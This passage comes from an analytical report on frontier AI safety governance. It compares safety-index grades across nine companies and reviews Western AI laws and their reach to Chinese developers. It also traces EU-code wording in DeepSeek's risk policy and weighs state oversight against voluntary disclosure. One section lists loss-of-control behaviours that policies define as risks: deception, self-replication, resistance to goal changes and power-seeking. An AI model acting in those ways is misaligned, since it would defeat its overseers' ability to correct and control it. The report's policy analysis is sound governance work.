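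Two of these companies then announced pauses anyway. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, according to 刘. On 30 November, Anthropic also said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). These decisions suggest that companies with weaker pledges don't always act less cautiously, but the decisions are voluntary and reversible. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model but not whether a training run has stopped.

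### What the two indexes measure

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded each company in each area. The Institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The table shows the overall scores and the results in the three most relevant areas.

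| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

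The Chinese company DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral all received an F overall, the lowest grade. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything. If one of the seven reviewers had raised Alibaba's overall grade by a third of a letter, its score would have risen by about 0.04, enough to pass Z.ai.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Institute used model cards, research papers, other public material, and responses to its survey from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. It also used results from outside benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, but did not inspect internal records. A high grade in risk assessment therefore means that a company has described good tests, but doesn't confirm that it ran them as described. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a low grade.

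Some indicators also favour Western companies. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators concern G7 reporting, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, a 2025 statement on superintelligence and the Institute's own survey. The index has no indicator for the Chinese Industry Alliance commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed. This choice of indicators may have lowered the Chinese companies' overall scores, but it can't explain their F grades for risk assessment, which depend on dangerous-capability tests, trials with people and outside evaluation.

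The index helps with the disagreement over whether Z.ai has published a safety framework. The Institute listed one in November 2025, but its July 2026 report says the company has none. Z.ai had a good opportunity to point one out when it answered the survey, so the later report is fairly strong evidence that there wasn't a full framework.

The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, exactly six months before DeepSeek published its policy, so DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date. If the policy earned a C-, the same grade as Meta's, and the six areas had equal weight, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most about 0.28, to 0.75, which is above xAI but below Alibaba. To rise much further, DeepSeek would have to publish test results, protect whistleblowers and arrange regular outside evaluation.

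Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing how they build, test and distribute their models. DeepSeek got 32 points and Alibaba 26, compared with 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google, 35 for OpenAI, 31 for Meta, 18 for Mistral and 14 for xAI. The average for all 13 companies was about 41.

DeepSeek was three points behind OpenAI on that index, even though OpenAI's AI Safety Index score was almost five times as high. Many of the Stanford points are for technical details, and DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed papers about its models. It was much less open about its data, and Stanford CRFM gave it no credit for its account of how it acquired them. IBM got 95 points, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than either DeepSeek or OpenAI does. Together, the two indexes show that a company can be open about a model's design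 while saying little about its dangers, but neither can verify a particular safety claim.

### Laws behind Western disclosure

Governments have turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. GovAI traces parts of the laws in California, New York and the EU to companies' frameworks. Details below about New York's law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and details about Illinois's law come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

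| Law | When it applies | Main duties for large developers | Could it reach Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | On paper, if they meet the size limits |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | On paper, if they meet the size limits |
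| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Probably on similar terms |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft | Yes, if they offer a covered model in the EU |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it prohibits all developers it covers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for OpenAI or Google, but the law gives employees and prosecutors a specific rule to cite. If DeepSeek skipped a promised test and no such law covered the company, outsiders could embarrass it but probably couldn't take it to court for breaking its policy.

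The Illinois audits could have a larger effect, because an independent auditor will have to examine each large developer's internal practices every year. Their value will depend on what they cover, since an auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework perfectly even if the framework is weak.

#### Which laws reach China

California's law doesn't exempt foreign companies, but it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duty to publish a framework applies only above $500 million in annual revenue. Alibaba and Tencent easily meet the revenue test. The computing test is harder. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

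operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of California's limit. A model with three times as many active parameters, trained on three times as many tokens, would need nine times as many operations, about 3 × 10²⁵, which is still below the limit.

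The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. The larger model in this example would be well above the threshold. The law applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and making weights available for download can count as doing so. Open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork, but not from the duties on systemic risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

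EU law is therefore much more likely than US state law to apply to DeepSeek's larger models. Enforcement would still be difficult, because DeepSeek could ignore a fine and the EU can't recall weights already downloaded. The EU could put more pressure on Alibaba, which has a cloud business in Europe. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the law.

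### European language in DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's wording closely resembles the EU code. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (National Business Daily, 2026) reports that the policy gives both "systemic" and "frontier" as names for these risks, then uses "systemic" throughout. EU law also uses "systemic", whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, the source of DeepSeek's red lines, has "frontier" in its title. The code requires companies to consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek covers the same four areas but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

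The definition of loss of control is even closer. According to 赵, DeepSeek's examples are self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal changes, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI systems without human direction. The EU code has almost the same definition and gives the same seven examples in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

DeepSeek's policy also matches the code in other ways. Under the code, companies look for the sources of a risk in a model's capabilities and propensities, among other things, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). DeepSeek also distinguishes capabilities from propensities when it tests models. The code has companies decide whether to proceed by judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and DeepSeek requires a safety margin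 for L3 weights. In some cases, the code also has companies publish a summary of their framework, and DeepSeek calls its document a policy summary.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks and has separate sections on accepting systemic risk, allocating responsibility for it, and "critical safety incidents", the term in California's law. OpenAI seems to have written one document with several regulators in mind, and DeepSeek may have done something similar.

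None of this proves that DeepSeek was preparing to comply with EU law. It could have taken the language from version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which may itself have drawn on the code. Or it might have used the code because it was one of the most detailed texts available. The policy appeared four months after the EU gained the power to impose fines, which fits a legal motive, but also about a week after Concordia AI's evaluation.

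Parts of DeepSeek's policy fit Chinese rules better than Western frameworks. China's 2023 measures on ethics review require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and almost the same name. The measures also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek reportedly invites outside experts only when necessary. If its committee is meant to satisfy the measures, DeepSeek should be able to name at least one outside member.

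The policy also falls short of the EU code in places. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, lists four responsibilities that companies must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. DeepSeek's committee both oversees the policy and carries it out, so it may be checking its own work. The separate evaluation team helps, but press accounts don't identify who checks the committee. ChinaTechNews advises organisations that follow EU rules to test DeepSeek's weights themselves before using them for high-risk purposes.

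### Can state regulation replace voluntary disclosure?

There is a reasonable argument that Chinese companies don't need to publish as much because the state already checks them. A company must file a chatbot with regulators before opening it to the public, and officials can refuse the filing. SB 53 gives California no power to block a launch. Chinese regulators can also see confidential material that a company would never put in a model card, and a company can't withdraw from the system when competition gets tougher. The AI Safety Index gives this argument some support, since it found that voluntary pledges had weakened and called companies' stated commitments an unreliable guide to what they do.

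Chinese companies also do better in areas where regulation is strong. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C- for current harms, above Meta, xAI and Mistral. This area includes harmful answers and privacy, which Chinese rules cover in detail, but also military use and other subjects. Both companies received an F for risk assessment, the area closest to tests for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The national standard doesn't explicitly cover any of these three risks. One would expect this pattern if regulation improved the behaviour it covered and did little elsewhere.

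The filing system may also be too busy for detailed checks. By April 2025, the register had 3,739 tools from around 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 a month, according to MEXC. That is roughly 12 to 14 accepted tools per working day nationwide, not counting failed applications. Provincial offices share the work, but few could spend weeks trying to bring out a model's hidden abilities. Rejected applicants often get little explanation, which makes it harder for other companies to learn from their mistakes.

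State control also varies over time. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which China loosens its rules when its leaders feel behind in technology and tightens them when they feel strong. A company that does only what regulators ask would become less careful in the loose periods, when it was trying hardest to catch up. Companies can also weaken their published commitments under pressure, but outsiders can compare the old and new versions. Anthropic, for example, publishes a marked-up copy of each recent revision.

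The index's reviewers say Chinese companies rely too much on the state. They call leaving the most severe risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" and say the companies' grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation. The report gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, almost word for word, even though it says Z.ai is more open than the others and has done some safety research of its own. The criticism is therefore more useful as a description of the group than as a judgement of any one company.

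Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers have treated safety mainly as a matter of compliance. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it in December 2025. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of the Chinese releases it examined. Companies may have run tests privately, but a company that saw public trust as part of safety would have more reason to publish the results. Even the DeepSeek and Alibaba researchers who praised parts of China's regulation argued in their paper that leading companies should adopt independent verification.

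Companies may also stay silent for commercial reasons. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, told Digitimes that American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money, whereas Chinese companies stay discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. If she is right, a Chinese company's silence is weaker evidence that it neglects safety than an American company's would be. Long reports from American companies are also weaker evidence of concern for safety than they seem.

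Western companies also respond to regulation. The index notes that several American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and Anthropic writes separate documents to comply with laws such as SB 53. Unlike Chinese rules, Western laws require large developers to report on catastrophic risks and make some of that information public. If Chinese regulators required tests for biological and cyber risks and published the scores, companies that now do the minimum would have to disclose much more.

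Events since June have weakened the charge of passivity for at least some companies. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an evaluation it couldn't veto, which reported serious weaknesses. No published Chinese rule appears to have required either step. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but it may have done so to prepare for new export rules. The clearest evidence against the charge would be a company publishing bad results from its own severe-risk tests on launch day, without a regulator asking for them.
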